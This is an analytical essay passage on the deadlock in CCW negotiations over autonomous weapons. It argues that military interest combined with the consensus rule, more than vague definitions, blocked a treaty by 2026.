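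Bareis and Bächle partly blame confused and deliberately vague terms for the deadlock. This was a reasonable explanation when they wrote, before the provisional agreement of December 2025. Delegates had spent years on the definition, and a state could use up a lot of their time by insisting on one that only an impossible machine would meet. But it doesn't explain the position of the United States, which has long had a clear definition of its own. In September 2026 the experts agreed on elements of a definition and the dispute over a treaty continued, which weakens the explanation further.

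The consensus rule mattered in November, since the proposal for a protocol would probably have passed if the conference had voted. But the rule only lets states block a proposal, and they don't always do so, as the ban on blinding lasers shows.

Military interest is the most likely reason some states use their veto here, though governments rarely say so. Russia and the United States cite existing law and voluntary norms, and India told the experts in 2021 that autonomy in a weapon's critical functions would make it more precise and avoid human errors. These governments may believe their arguments, but Russia, the United States, India and Turkey all make or are developing weapons with autonomous functions, and all four have resisted binding rules. Russia also rejected a text that left the instrument's legal force undecided, which suggests that it objected to limits of any kind more than to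 a particular definition.

The record therefore supports the view that military interest and the consensus rule together were the main cause of the deadlock in 2026. Neither would have been enough alone, because the rule only causes deadlock when some states object, and those states would have lost the argument in Geneva without it. The evidence is less clear for the years before about 2019, because vague definitions and talk of machines far in the future may have let opponents avoid refusing openly.

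States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW without the objectors, as many governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Løvold thinks they will now have to. Such a treaty could cover the Phalanx, the Harpy and even targeting software if its members agreed, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
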